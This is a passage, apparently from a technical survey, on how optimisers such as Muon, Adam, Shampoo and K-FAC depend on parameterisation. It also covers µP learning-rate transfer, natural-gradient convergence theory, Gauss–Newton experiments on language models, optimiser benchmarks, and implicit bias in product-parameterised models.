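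If c is the same for every matrix, changing the learning rate corrects for it. But in a transformer, c can differ between matrices. The attention scores depend on the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, so doubling one and halving the other leaves every prediction unchanged. Kim gives an example with two numbers, a and b, and the loss ½(ab)². With η = 0.01, Adam behaving like sign descent lowers each number by 0.01. The product falls from 1 to 0.980 if the numbers start at (1, 1), but to 0.899 if they start at (10, 0.1). Muon gives the same results because UVᵀ for a single number is its sign.

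Kim measured the effect in a 124-million-parameter language model. After 10,000 training steps, Kim rescaled pairs of matrices in opposite directions, by larger factors in deeper layers, and trained for another 5,000 steps with AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay. The rescaling changed the validation loss by less than 0.0001 at first. But the final perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token, so lower is better) was 24.6, compared with 20.8 for the original model. When Kim rescaled each pair every 50 steps to give its two matrices equal Frobenius norms, the perplexity returned to within 0.02 of the original.

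These imbalances were deliberate. In a 101-million-parameter model that Kim trained normally, the query and key matrices ended with norms that differed by only about 16%, and rebalancing them made almost no difference. In Pythia 410M, however, the norms drift apart by a factor of up to about 6 in deep layers.

### Rotating and stretching a layer's inputs

Changes of parameterisation can also mix a layer's inputs or outputs. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) states the general requirement that transforming the gradient and then computing the step should give the same result as computing the step and then transforming it.

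Muon meets this requirement for rotations. If we rotate the inputs with a matrix Q and replace W with WQᵀ, so that the layer computes the same function, the gradient changes from USVᵀ to USVᵀQᵀ. Muon's step is then −ηUVᵀQᵀ, and rotating back gives the original step, −ηUVᵀ. The same holds for rotations of the outputs.

Adam fails this test, which is why rotating the gradient changed its step in the SOAP example. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) treats this kind of dependence as a source of error in the optimiser.

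Stretching the inputs does affect Muon. If we double the first input and halve the weights that multiply it, the gradient has rows (4, 1) and (2, 2), and UVᵀ has rows (0.99, −0.16) and (0.16, 0.99). In terms of the original weights, Muon now subtracts η times the matrix with rows (1.97, −0.16) and (0.33, 0.99), whereas before the change it subtracted η times the identity. Undamped K-FAC would take the same step before and after the change.

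Muon can also be made invariant to stretching, which Sengupta and colleagues do by whitening the inputs inside the optimiser. They prove that the exact version takes the same step after any invertible linear change of the inputs. But greater invariance does not guarantee faster training. In their language model, a slightly damped version raised the final loss by 0.02 to 0.06. They explain that whitening concentrates the step in input directions that vary little, so a step of the same Frobenius norm changes the layer's outputs less.

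Muon's step also depends on how programmers group weights into matrices, which makes no difference to gradient descent or Adam. Suppose two matrices each have a single row and both gradients are (1, 0). Muon moves each row by η if it handles the matrices separately. If the programmer stacks them into one matrix, the gradient's only nonzero singular value is √2. Muon scales this value to 1, so each row moves by about 0.71η.

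This happens in practice because some transformer code stores the query, key and value matrices as one matrix. In tests by Sengupta and colleagues, handling the three separately lowered the final loss by 0.025, and the combined version would have needed about 7% more training data to catch up. The runs were short, with less than one token per parameter. Splitting the matrices further, by attention head, gave a worse result than separating the three.

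### Maximal update parameterisation

One can also keep a simple optimiser and choose the parameterisation to suit it. Weight normalisation does this for a single network, and maximal update parameterisation (µP) does it for a family of networks of different widths. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues developed µP and showed in 2021 how to use it to transfer hyperparameters from small models to large ones.

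In a layer with d inputs, each of size about 1, every output is a sum of d terms. The initial weights are random, so these terms partly cancel and their sum grows like √d. Giving the weights a standard deviation of 1/√d therefore keeps the output's size near 1 at any width. In a training step, however, the change in each weight is correlated with the input it multiplies, so the terms in the output's change reinforce one another and their sum grows like d.

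If sign-like Adam moves every weight by 0.001, an output can change by 0.128 when d = 128 but by 4.1 when d = 4,096. A learning rate that was modest for the narrow layer would therefore be too large for the wide one. Dividing the wide layer's learning rate by 32 brings the change back to 0.128.

Qiu and colleagues reduce µP to the condition that each step changes every layer's output by an amount that does not grow or shrink as the width increases. The initial weights follow the 1/√d rule except in the last layer, where their standard deviation is 1/d. The last layer needs smaller weights because training moves the features that enter it in line with its weights. If each of 4,096 features moves by 0.1 in the direction that raises the output, weights of size 1/64 raise it by 6.4 and weights of size 1/4,096 raise it by 0.1.

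The learning rate then depends on the optimiser. Muon's rule follows from a single training example, for which G = δxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and δ is the gradient with respect to its output. UVᵀ is δxᵀ divided by the lengths of δ and x. Multiplied by x, it gives a vector as long as x, about √d_in, spread over d_out outputs. Each output therefore changes by about η√(d_in/d_out), and the learning rate has to scale as the inverse of that square root:

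| Optimiser | Learning rate proportional to | If a hidden layer's inputs and outputs both become 8 times wider |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | d_out/d_in | unchanged |
| Adam | 1/d_in | divided by 8 |
| Muon; Shampoo with exponent −1/4 | √(d_out/d_in) | unchanged |
| Shampoo with exponent −1/2 | 1 | unchanged |

Even where the hidden layers need no change, the first and last layers usually do, since only one of their dimensions grows with the width. Shampoo with the exponent −1/2, which also passed the test with W = cW′, is the exception. Its learning rate is the same in every layer, though its damping still has to scale with d_in/d_out. (These rules are for Shampoo without blocking.)

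The same test explains why a learning-rate rule is also a parameterisation. Under sign-like Adam, the change in W scales as c, so setting c = 128/d_in and starting W′ at 1/c times its usual size has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 128/d_in. One can then use a single learning rate for every width. Under gradient descent, the change scales as c², so the same c would shorten the step too much.

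Jacot and colleagues' parameterisation also depends on width, but in very wide networks each hidden feature barely changes during training and the tangent kernel stays constant. µP makes the features in every layer change as much as possible while keeping the outputs from growing without bound.

### Reusing a learning rate on a larger model

If each layer changes by the same amount at every width, the best learning rate should also stay about the same. Researchers can then find it by trial and error on a small model and reuse it on a large one, a method called µTransfer. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits Hayou (2026) with the first formal proof that the learning rate transfers across widths. The proof covers only networks made of linear layers, so the evidence for other networks is experimental.

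Qiu and colleagues tuned the learning rate on transformers of width 128 and reused it at widths up to 4,096, training each model on 100 million tokens. For every optimiser they tried, µP gave a lower loss than one unscaled learning rate for all layers. In longer runs, with 20 tokens per parameter, a learning rate tuned at width 256 was close to optimal up to width 2,048, whereas without µP the best rate fell substantially as the models grew.

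They caution against relying on the rule alone when the width changes more than tenfold, because Everett and colleagues found in a larger study using Adam that µP could set the learning rate much too high.

Depth needs a separate rule because each transformer block adds its output to a running total, so more blocks mean a larger combined change. Qiu and colleagues divided each block's output by the number of layers and adjusted the learning rates to match, which let them reuse a learning rate from 3 layers at up to 192. A competing rule, Depth-µP, divides by the square root of the number of layers. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) found that a version of Depth-µP failed to transfer the learning rate across depths for Muon, while the first rule worked approximately.

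### Where transfer breaks down

The derivation of µP lets the width grow without limit while the batch size and the number of steps stay fixed, so the number of large singular values in the gradient is small compared with the width. Real training uses millions of tokens per batch and thousands of steps, and methods like Shampoo enlarge the small singular values, so the updates spread over many more directions.

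This causes trouble for optimisers that fix the typical size of an update's entries. Qiu and colleagues saw the best learning rate rise with width for Shampoo with grafting and for AdaMuon, which applies Adam to Muon's output. Suppose a 1,024 × 1,024 update has entries of typical size 1. Its largest singular value is 1,024 if it acts in a single direction, but only 32 if it is spread equally over all 1,024 directions. A rule derived for the first case makes the step 32 times too small in the second, as measured by the spectral norm.

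Under µP, one step should change the last layer's features by the same amount at every width. This failed even sooner with SOAP, where the change already varied with width after ten training steps. In the infinite-width calculation, the rotated gradient has only a few nonzero entries, but in real networks most entries are nonzero.

Two changes largely fixed these problems. The first was to use blocks of a fixed size, which helped because widening a layer then adds blocks without enlarging them. The second was to rescale every update so that its largest singular value is exactly √(d_out/d_in). This enforces the intended size directly instead of relying on the infinite-width approximation, and it takes two matrix–vector products per layer at each step.

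Muon already controls the size of its update this way, but that may not be enough for the learning rate to transfer across widths. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) found that Muon's best learning rate still drifted noticeably with width under µP, and points out that Muon constrains the updates but not the weights. Fixing the spectral norm of both gave stable transfer and a lower loss.

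Weight decay has to scale with width as well. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that µTransfer helps mainly early in training unless one also adjusts the weight decay. Qiu and colleagues found that the fraction by which each step shrinks the weights should be proportional to 1/width for AdamW, Muon and Shampoo. AdamW often follows this rule by accident, because standard software multiplies the decay by the learning rate, which µP already divides by the width. Muon's learning rate in hidden layers stays constant as width grows, so its decay needs a separate correction. It is still unknown why 1/width works for such different optimisers.

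Errors in these rules can hide the differences between optimisers. In the same experiments, AdamW needed about 1.4 times as much computation as Muon, SOAP or Shampoo at every model size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when both the learning rate and the weight decay followed the right rules. When Muon used AdamW's rules instead, its ratio fell below 1.1 at the largest size.

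## Whether natural-gradient methods train networks faster

A training method can save examples, steps or computation, and saving one does not guarantee saving the others. The oldest theoretical result about the natural gradient is about the number of examples needed, and later theorems are about the number of steps. People who train large models care mostly about computation and time.

### Using each example once

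Amari's result is about online learning, which uses each example once, when it arrives. Batch learning keeps all the examples and finds the parameters that fit them best, so Amari notes that it is usually more accurate. With the natural gradient, however, online learning loses nothing in the long run. The k-th update uses the gradient from one example and a learning rate of 1/k. After k examples, the covariance matrix of the error in the parameters is approximately

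F⁻¹/k,

where F is the Fisher matrix at the optimum. By the Cramér–Rao bound, a theorem in statistics, no unbiased estimate from k examples can have a smaller covariance. A method that reaches this limit is called Fisher efficient.

For example, suppose we want to estimate the mean μ of a Gaussian with known standard deviation σ. For an observation y, the gradient is (μ − y)/σ² and F is 1/σ², so the natural gradient is μ − y. With a learning rate of 1/k, the k-th update moves μ a fraction 1/k of the way to the new observation, so μ is the average of the observations so far, which is also the best batch estimate.

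With the same learning rate, an ordinary gradient step is a hundredth as long when σ = 10 as when σ = 1, so about 87% of the initial error remains after a million observations. Multiplying the learning rate by 100 fixes this. But if the model also has to estimate a second mean, with σ = 1, the higher rate makes the variance of that estimate about 50 times larger than it needs to be.

Martens points out several limits of Amari's result:

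- The proof assumes that training converges to the global optimum, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.
- Each step uses a Fisher matrix averaged over the whole training distribution, although the gradient comes from a single example. For a network, that usually means a full pass through the data at every step.
- The model must match the training distribution exactly at the optimum.
- The result holds in the limit of many steps and may say little about a realistic number of them.

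Fisher efficiency also does not separate the natural gradient from ordinary stochastic gradient descent as clearly as it seems to. Amari and colleagues (2000) wrote in *Adaptive Method of Realizing Natural Gradient Learning for Multilayer Perceptrons* that the conventional method is not Fisher efficient. But Martens proves that, on a quadratic loss, stochastic gradient descent with a constant learning rate reaches the same asymptotic rate if one averages all the parameter vectors it visits. A larger step in some direction makes each parameter vector noisier, but it also makes successive vectors less correlated, so averaging removes more of the noise. In the limit the two effects cancel exactly, so the choice of preconditioner does not affect the asymptotic rate.

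The preconditioner does affect how quickly the influence of the starting point fades. In Martens's bounds for averaged parameters, this part of the error falls as 1/k² after k steps, with or without curvature information. But in a direction with a hundredth of the greatest curvature, it is 10,000 times larger for stochastic gradient descent than for a method that uses curvature. Martens argues that this part often matters more in practice, because people stop training long before noise accounts for most of the error. Large batches reduce the noise, so they should favour the natural gradient.

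### Convergence in very wide networks

Amari's result assumes convergence, whereas Zhang, Martens and Grosse (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, prove it for networks that start from random weights. They use squared error and compute each step from the whole training set. Let J stack the Jacobians of all N training examples. The proof needs two conditions:

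- At the start, the rows of J are linearly independent, so the parameters can change each training output without changing the others.
- J stays nearly constant in a region around the starting point that is large enough to contain the whole training run.

Each step with learning rate η then multiplies the training loss by at most 1 − η, provided η is below a limit that approaches 1 as J becomes more stable.

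This follows from viewing the natural gradient as a projection. The first condition makes every desired change in the training outputs achievable, so a small step moves each output a fraction η of the way to its target. The second condition keeps this approximately true for larger steps.

Gradient descent moves the outputs at speeds that depend on the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel. Suppose these are 100 and 1, after division by N. With η = 0.01, one step removes all the error in the first direction but only 1% of the error in the second. The error in the second direction takes about 460 steps to fall to a hundredth of its initial size. The natural gradient with η = 0.5 reduces the error in both directions by at least that much in seven steps.

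Zhang and colleagues show that both conditions hold with high probability for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, if only the first layer is trained and no two inputs are parallel. The required number of hidden units grows with the fourth power of the number of examples, N. For 1,000 examples it is on the order of a trillion, even before other factors in the bound. The natural-gradient guarantee allows a learning rate that does not shrink with N, while comparable guarantees for gradient descent allow a rate of order 1/N. Both are worst-case guarantees, so the gap between them may overstate the difference in actual speed.

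Karakida and Osawa (2020), in *Understanding Approximate Fisher Information for Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent*, extend the analysis to approximate Fisher matrices in infinitely wide networks. If G is the approximation, the condition for fast training is

JG⁻¹Jᵀ/N = αI

for some positive number α. A step then moves every training output the same fraction αη of the way to its target. With η = 1/α, training finishes in one step, as it does with the exact Fisher matrix and η = 1.

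If G has one block per layer and omits the links between layers, α equals the number of layers L, because each layer's update makes the whole correction, as in the two-weight network. Dividing the learning rate by L removes the overshoot, and the approximation then trains as fast as the exact method. K-FAC also meets the condition if the network has one output and the training inputs are linearly independent. An approximation with a separate block for each unit meets it under a further assumption.

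Keeping more of the Fisher matrix does not always help. An approximation that also includes the links between neighbouring layers works for networks with three or four layers but not five, because the matrix describing those links then has no inverse. When Karakida and Osawa trained a five-layer network this way, training diverged as the damping approached zero. Diagonal approximations keep too little of the matrix, and in Karakida and Osawa's tests they came closer to the condition for fast convergence than gradient descent did but never met it, even in wide networks.

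All these theorems apply to networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models during training. They also measure speed by the number of steps, without accounting for how much computation each step takes.

### Full Gauss–Newton steps in language models

In earlier experiments on smaller networks, curvature information reduced the number of training steps. Martens and Grosse reported that K-FAC could be faster overall than stochastic gradient descent with momentum because it made much more progress per update. *On the Promise of the Stochastic Generalized Gauss-Newton Method for Training DNNs* (2020) found that a Gauss–Newton method that computes its steps by conjugate gradients often needed substantially fewer iterations than stochastic gradient descent.

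Abreu and colleagues wanted to know how much today's optimisers lose by approximating the curvature. They trained language models of 45 and 150 million parameters with the full Gauss–Newton matrix, which is the same as the Fisher matrix for these models. They never formed the matrix. Each update has four stages:

1. Replace the network with its linear approximation at the current parameters.
2. Replace the cross-entropy loss on that linear model with a quadratic approximation. The minimum of the resulting function is the Gauss–Newton step.
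3. Search for the minimum with many small steps of an ordinary optimiser, using a new portion of the batch for each. Muon worked better than AdamW as this inner optimiser.
4. Try several fractions of the resulting step, from the whole step down to a quarter of it, and keep the one with the lowest true loss.

In the layerwise version, each layer goes through this process separately while the others stay fixed, and the last stage then applies to all the changes together. This version needed smaller fractions to remain stable, as one would expect if each layer's change is computed to make the whole correction.

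The main test counted the steps that the 150-million-parameter model needed to reach a loss of 3.25. Each method used a batch so large that enlarging it further would hardly have reduced the number of steps:

| Method | Tokens per batch | Steps | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Gauss–Newton | 240 million | 54 | 13 billion |
| Layerwise Gauss–Newton | 120 million | 78 | 9 billion |
| SOAP | 240 million | 292 | 70 billion |
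| Muon | 40 million | about 860 | about 35 billion |

Each of the 54 Gauss–Newton steps consists of many inner Muon steps. Each inner step used 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so one Gauss–Newton update on 240 million tokens contains about 1,800 Muon steps, and the whole run contains almost 100,000. These steps have to run one after another, so the method does not shorten training even with unlimited hardware. Abreu and colleagues report that their implementation is roughly 1.5 times slower than standard training. The Gauss–Newton and SOAP runs in this test took 15 to 30 days, compared with two to three days for AdamW and Muon.

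The method does not need less data than ordinary small-batch training either. Abreu and colleagues treat Muon, applied directly to the real network with the inner batch size, as the limit of what their method can achieve. Muon used this way takes the same kind of small steps on the same data, but on the true loss instead of an approximation. They present their method as a target for methods that need less computation, not as a practical optimiser. A method that computed the same update without a long inner loop could spread each huge batch over many machines and finish sooner.

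The advantage also depends on batch size, as Martens's analysis would suggest. When every method trained on 3 billion tokens, Gauss–Newton and SOAP performed similarly with batches of up to 4 million tokens. With batches of 120 million tokens, Gauss–Newton reached a loss of 3.45 in 20 steps, while AdamW ended above 4.4. But AdamW reached a slightly lower loss, 3.4, with batches of 1.2 million tokens.

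The gain changed little when the second stage kept the full cross-entropy loss instead of its quadratic approximation. The layerwise version performed nearly as well as full Gauss–Newton, so the links between layers account for only a small part of the gap between SOAP and full Gauss–Newton. Most of the gap seems to come from how practical methods approximate the curvature within each layer.

The inner search did not find the exact minimum, which weakens this inference. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that the results depended on the inner optimiser and improved when each search started from the result of the last. After a single inner step, the update would be much like an ordinary Muon step. The longer search moves the update towards the Gauss–Newton step, but some of Muon's bias towards certain directions may remain.

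### Benchmarks of practical optimisers

The optimisers used for large models are only loosely related to the natural gradient, and their gains are much smaller. Abreu and colleagues cite a 28% advantage for Shampoo over Adam in the AlgoPerf competition and an improvement of about 50% for Muon over AdamW in language models of up to 16 billion parameters. The 1.4-fold advantage over AdamW that Qiu and colleagues measured is in the same range.

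In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi compared 11 optimisers on models with 124 to 720 million parameters. They trained 2,900 models, using about 30,000 GPU hours. For each optimiser, model size and batch size, they tuned the settings on runs of roughly 20 tokens per parameter and mostly reused those settings for longer runs.

At 720 million parameters, AdEMAMix and MARS performed best. AdEMAMix adds a second, slower running average of the gradient to AdamW, and MARS reduces noise in the gradient, so their gains do not come from a closer approximation to the Fisher matrix. SOAP and D-Muon (a version of Muon that applies weight decay to all parameters) clearly beat AdamW in short runs of the smallest model, but AdamW narrowed the gap as training continued. Sophia, which Semenov and colleagues describe as using the diagonal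 of the Fisher matrix, diverged in long runs of that model.

Small choices in the setup, such as which version of a method a benchmark includes, can reverse such rankings. With small batches, the original Muon did worse than AdamW, whereas the D-Muon variant was the best method in the shortest runs.

Khona and colleagues made the comparison at a much larger scale, with models of 8, 30 and 72 billion parameters and 1 to 3 trillion training tokens. Tuning each optimiser separately would have taken too much computation, so they transferred learning rates between optimisers by matching the typical size of the weight changes. Muon and SOAP both reached a lower training loss than AdamW, and SOAP had a slight edge over Muon. The scores on downstream tests are less consistent:

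| Test | 30B, AdamW | 30B, Muon | 72B, AdamW | 72B, Muon with doubled batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| Coding, average | 62.2 | 62.2 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Mathematics, average | 79.7 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Common sense, average | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.7 | 83.3 |

At 72 billion parameters, Muon gained 4.5 points in coding and lost 3.2 in mathematics. The runs compared also differed in more than the optimiser, because only those with enlarged batches started with small batches and gradually increased them.

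The advantage was again clearer with large batches. AdamW deteriorated as the batch grew, while Muon and SOAP remained stable with up to 100 million tokens per batch. Khona and colleagues suggest that AdamW's running average of squared gradients becomes a poor guide to step size when there is little noise. This explanation differs from Martens's, and the experiments test neither directly.

### Whether closeness to the natural gradient matters

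In *Gradient Descent on Neurons and its Link to Approximate Second-Order Optimization*, Benzing (2022) found that K-FAC performed significantly better than exact second-order updates. If K-FAC worked because it resembles the natural gradient, exact updates should perform at least as well. Benzing concludes that K-FAC's approximations leave it not closely related to second-order updates.

The alternative in the title is gradient descent on neurons. Instead of asking how the weights should change, one asks how each layer's outputs should change on each example, and then finds the weight change that comes closest to producing those changes. The resulting step is

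−η(∇_W h)A⁻¹,

which is the K-FAC step without the factor G⁻¹. In the earlier example of a layer with inputs 9 and 11, this step still corrects the predictions at 11 and leaves the correct ones at 9 unchanged. The only difference is that the second output, which has a standard deviation of 2, moves a quarter as far as it would under K-FAC. On this account, K-FAC owes its success mainly to its correction for the layer's inputs, and the resemblance to the Fisher matrix is largely incidental.

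Karakida and Osawa's theorem explains how K-FAC can leave out much of the Fisher matrix and still train networks as fast as the exact natural gradient, but it doesn't explain how K-FAC could train them faster.

*Towards Guided Descent* (2025) suggests a reason. In neural networks, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is often a billion or more times the smallest, which makes exact inverses unreliable. If the true curvature in some direction is 0.001 and a noisy estimate gives 0.0001, the step in that direction is ten times too long. Approximations tend to moderate extreme eigenvalues, and running averages over many batches make the estimates more stable. However, damping also moderates extreme eigenvalues, and exact methods can use it. With damping of λ = 0.01, the same error would make the step only 9% longer than the damped step based on the true curvature. The explanation therefore holds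 only if K-FAC's approximations do something that damping does not.

Other results favour following the natural gradient more closely. Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning methods generally scored better when their steps were closer to the natural gradient. On Müller and Zeinhofer's physics problems, exact natural-gradient steps with a suitable metric reached far lower errors than Adam. Abreu and colleagues found that training took fewer steps as the curvature matrix became more exact.

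Abreu and colleagues did not test K-FAC, though, and their largest gains came with batches of tens of millions of tokens or more, where gradient and curvature estimates have little noise. Exact curvature may help in that setting but hurt when the estimates are noisy, so both their result and Benzing's could be right. Running K-FAC and exact layerwise steps on the same model, with the same damping and a range of batch sizes, would test this.

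## How the parameterisation affects which solution is learned

An overparameterised model can fit its training data in many ways, and these fits can make very different predictions on new data. The inductive bias of training is whatever leads it to one fit rather than another. Under gradient descent, part of this bias comes from the parameterisation, so a method that does not depend on the parameterisation loses that part.

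### Sparse solutions from products of weights

A linear classifier multiplies each input feature xᵢ by a coefficient βᵢ, adds up the results and predicts the class from the sign of the sum. One can train the coefficients directly or write each of them as a product of L weights, one from each of L weight vectors:

βᵢ = w₁ᵢ w₂ᵢ ⋯ w_Lᵢ.

This model, a diagonal linear network, can represent every linear classifier whatever the value of L.

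If the L weights whose product is a coefficient start equal, the JJᵀ rule multiplies the coefficient's gradient by L|βᵢ|^(2−2/L). For example, two coefficients of 0.1 and 0.01 with equal gradients move equally fast if L = 1, but the larger one moves 10 times as fast if L = 2 and about 22 times as fast if L = 3. When L > 1, large coefficients therefore grow faster, while small ones stay close to zero.

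Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, study where gradient descent leads when some linear classifier gets every training example right. They use an exponential loss, which behaves much like cross-entropy and approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, so they ask which direction the weights take. Assuming that the loss approaches zero and that the weights and gradients settle into fixed directions, they prove that the weights end up pointing towards a stationary point of the problem of minimising the sum of the squared weights while giving every training example a score of at least 1 for its correct class.

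For a product model, we can restate this problem in terms of the coefficients βᵢ. Among sets of L weights with product βᵢ, the sum of squares is smallest when every weight has size |βᵢ|^(1/L), which makes the sum L|βᵢ|^(2/L). Minimising the sum of squared weights therefore means minimising Σ|βᵢ|^(2/L), which is the same as minimising the 2/L norm. (The p norm is (Σ|βᵢ|^p)^(1/p), though it is not strictly a norm when p is below 1.) Among all classifiers with the same 2/L norm, the solution has the largest margin, which is the lowest score on any training example.

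For example, suppose the only training example has features (2, 1) and belongs to the positive class. The coefficients (0.4, 0.2) and (0.5, 0) both give it a score of 1. The smallest sums of squared weights that produce them are:

| L | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4.32 | 2.83 |

Direct training tends to learn the classifier that uses both features, while the product models tend to learn the one that ignores the second. As L grows, Σ|βᵢ|^(2/L) approaches the number of nonzero coefficients, so the bias toward sparse solutions gets stronger.

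When L is greater than 2, a stationary point is not always the best solution. With L = 4, the coefficients (0, 1) are also a local minimum, although the sum of squares is 4.

Extra layers do not always have this effect. Gunasekar and colleagues show that a fully connected linear network with one output learns the same classifier as training the coefficients directly, whatever its depth. Linear convolutional networks with filters as wide as the input can represent the same classifiers, but for them the 2/L norm applies to the coefficients' frequency components, so training favours classifiers that use few frequencies.

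These results describe the limit of endless training, which may be far away. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues, 2020) studied the path towards that limit under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitesimal steps). If the initial weights are large, the model at first behaves as if it were linear in its weights, and training favours a small Euclidean norm. This changes only when the loss falls to about e^(−cα^L), where α is the size of the initial weights, L is the number of layers and c is a constant. Doubling α in a three-layer model therefore makes the exponent about eight times as large. In some cases the limiting behaviour appears only at losses far below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. At more realistic losses and initial weights, the bias matched neither the early bias nor the limiting one.

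In regression, squared error can reach zero at finite weights, so the starting point affects even the final solution. Take the same features (2, 1) with target 1, and write each coefficient as βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ² so that it can be positive or negative. If every u and v starts at α, gradient flow ends at these coefficients:

| α | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.199 |
| 0.1 | 0.467 | 0.067 |
| 0.01 | 0.496 | 0.007 |

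The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes this as a transition from the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of absolute values, to the Euclidean norm as the initial weights grow.

Most such results assume infinitesimal steps. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, extend them to ordinary and stochastic gradient descent with finite steps, for any number of layers. They prove that training reaches the solution that the theory for infinitesimal steps gives for a slightly different starting point. The difference shrinks in proportion to the step size, whereas an earlier analysis needed exponentially small steps.

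### Low-rank solutions from products of matrices

Matrix completion is the task of filling in the missing entries of a matrix. Suppose we know three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix, with 1 and 2 in the first row and 2 at the start of the second. Different ideas of simplicity give different values for the missing entry:

| Quantity to minimise | Missing entry |
|---|---|
| Sum of squared entries | 0 |
| Nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values | 1 |
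| Rank | 4 |

With 4 in the last place, the second row is twice the first, so the rank is 1.

In matrix completion, a matrix is fitted to its known entries and used to predict the missing ones. If the parameters are the matrix entries, gradient descent on the known entries never changes the missing ones. If the matrix is a product W₂W₁, each weight affects several entries, so fitting the known entries also changes the missing ones. In practice, gradient descent from small initial weights tends to find matrices of low rank, even when the factors are large enough to represent any matrix.

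*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) explains this tendency for products of N matrices. Under gradient flow, each singular value grows at a rate proportional to its size raised to the power 2 − 2/N, the same exponent as for the coefficients of a diagonal network. Large singular values therefore grow faster than small ones, and the difference increases with N. When few entries of a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 or 10 were known, products of three or four matrices recovered the missing entries much better than products of two.

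An earlier conjecture held that gradient descent on such products minimises the nuclear norm. Arora and colleagues found that this was true when many entries were known, but that with fewer known entries, training reached a lower effective rank and a higher nuclear norm. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) proves that for any norm, there is a set of known entries for which small steps and small initial weights do not guarantee the solution that minimises that norm.

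*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) shows that, with two factors and infinitesimally small initial weights, gradient flow is equivalent, under some assumptions, to a greedy algorithm that raises the rank one step at a time until the matrix fits the data. In the 2 × 2 example, this algorithm stops at rank 1 and fills in 4. With three or more factors, the result depends much less on how small the initial weights are.

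### When gradient flow is mirror descent

The bias of a parameterisation is easier to describe if gradient descent in that parameterisation matches a known method that acts directly on the coefficients. Mirror descent is such a method. It starts from a convex function R of the coefficients β and takes its gradient step in ∇R(β) instead of β. With infinitesimal steps, it becomes mirror flow,

dβ/dt = −(∇²R)⁻¹∇h,

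where h is the loss as a function of β. This is steepest descent with ∇²R, the second derivative of R, as the metric.

Gradient flow on the underlying weights moves β at the rate −JJᵀ∇h. β therefore follows a mirror flow if JJᵀ equals (∇²R)⁻¹ all along the path. This requires JJᵀ to depend only on β once training has started.

The two-weight network meets this requirement. Its JJᵀ is w₁² + w₂², which can also be written in terms of the slope s = w₁w₂:

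w₁² + w₂² = √((w₁² − w₂²)² + 4s²).

Gradient flow keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, so the starting weights and the current slope determine JJᵀ. The starts (1, 6) and (2, 3) therefore each have their own metric on slopes and their own R, though no single metric could describe both.

In linear regression with more coefficients than examples, if mirror flow converges to an exact fit, it converges to the exact fit closest to its starting point, with closeness defined by R. For the parameterisation βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ² with very small initial weights, this is approximately the exact fit whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values.

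Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* that gradient flow in any commuting parameterisation is a mirror flow, provided that J has full rank and a technical condition holds. Suppose the weights follow the gradient of one coefficient for a fixed time and then the gradient of another. The parameterisation is commuting if the order never affects the end point. The function R depends on the parameterisation and the starting weights but not on the loss. Diagonal networks have a commuting parameterisation because no two coefficients share a weight.

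Conversely, for smooth R, every mirror flow is gradient flow in some commuting parameterisation. The theory does not cover matrix factorisation, because the matrix entries share weights and the order of the moves matters. Li, Wang and colleagues prove that gradient flow on a matrix written as UUᵀ is not, in general, a mirror flow for any R. These equivalences are all for infinitesimal steps.

### What remains under the natural gradient

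In *Depth Without the Magic*, Kerekes, Mészáros and Huszár (2021) used the natural gradient to find out what happens to these biases when the training path no longer depends on the parameterisation.

Their first theorems are about linear classifiers. Multiplying the input features by any invertible matrix does not change the path that the predictions on the training examples follow. This rules out a preference for large margins in a fixed norm of the coefficients, because such norms depend on the units of the features. In the example with features (2, 1), the classifier with the smallest Euclidean norm is (0.4, 0.2). If we change the units of the first feature so that its value is 0.2 instead of 2, the smallest-norm classifier becomes (0.19, 0.96), or (0.019, 0.96) in the old units, and relies almost entirely on the second feature.

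Another theorem covers nonlinear networks as well as linear ones. It assumes infinitesimal steps, at least as many parameters as training examples, and a Jacobian that lets the training outputs change independently. Under cross-entropy loss, the log-odds of the correct class then grow at the same long-run rate for every training example. If the model starts by giving each class a probability of 0.5, the log-odds after time t are log(2eᵗ − 1), which is 1.49 at t = 1 and 5.69 at t = 5.

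The classifier therefore fits the labels, coded as +1 and −1, the way least-squares regression does. Gradient descent on the coefficients of a linear classifier instead ends at a solution that depends only on the examples nearest the boundary between the classes.

Kerekes and colleagues tested the effect on new data with 1,000 features drawn from a standard Gaussian, of which only the first 20 affected the label. With fewer examples than features, gradient descent on products of two or three weight vectors reached up to 90% accuracy, while the natural gradient with the training-set Fisher matrix stayed at chance. Estimating the Fisher matrix from a much larger sample improved the natural gradient's accuracy, but it remained below that of gradient descent. With 2,500 examples, gradient descent on the product of two weight vectors found the sparse pattern, but the natural gradient still did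 not.

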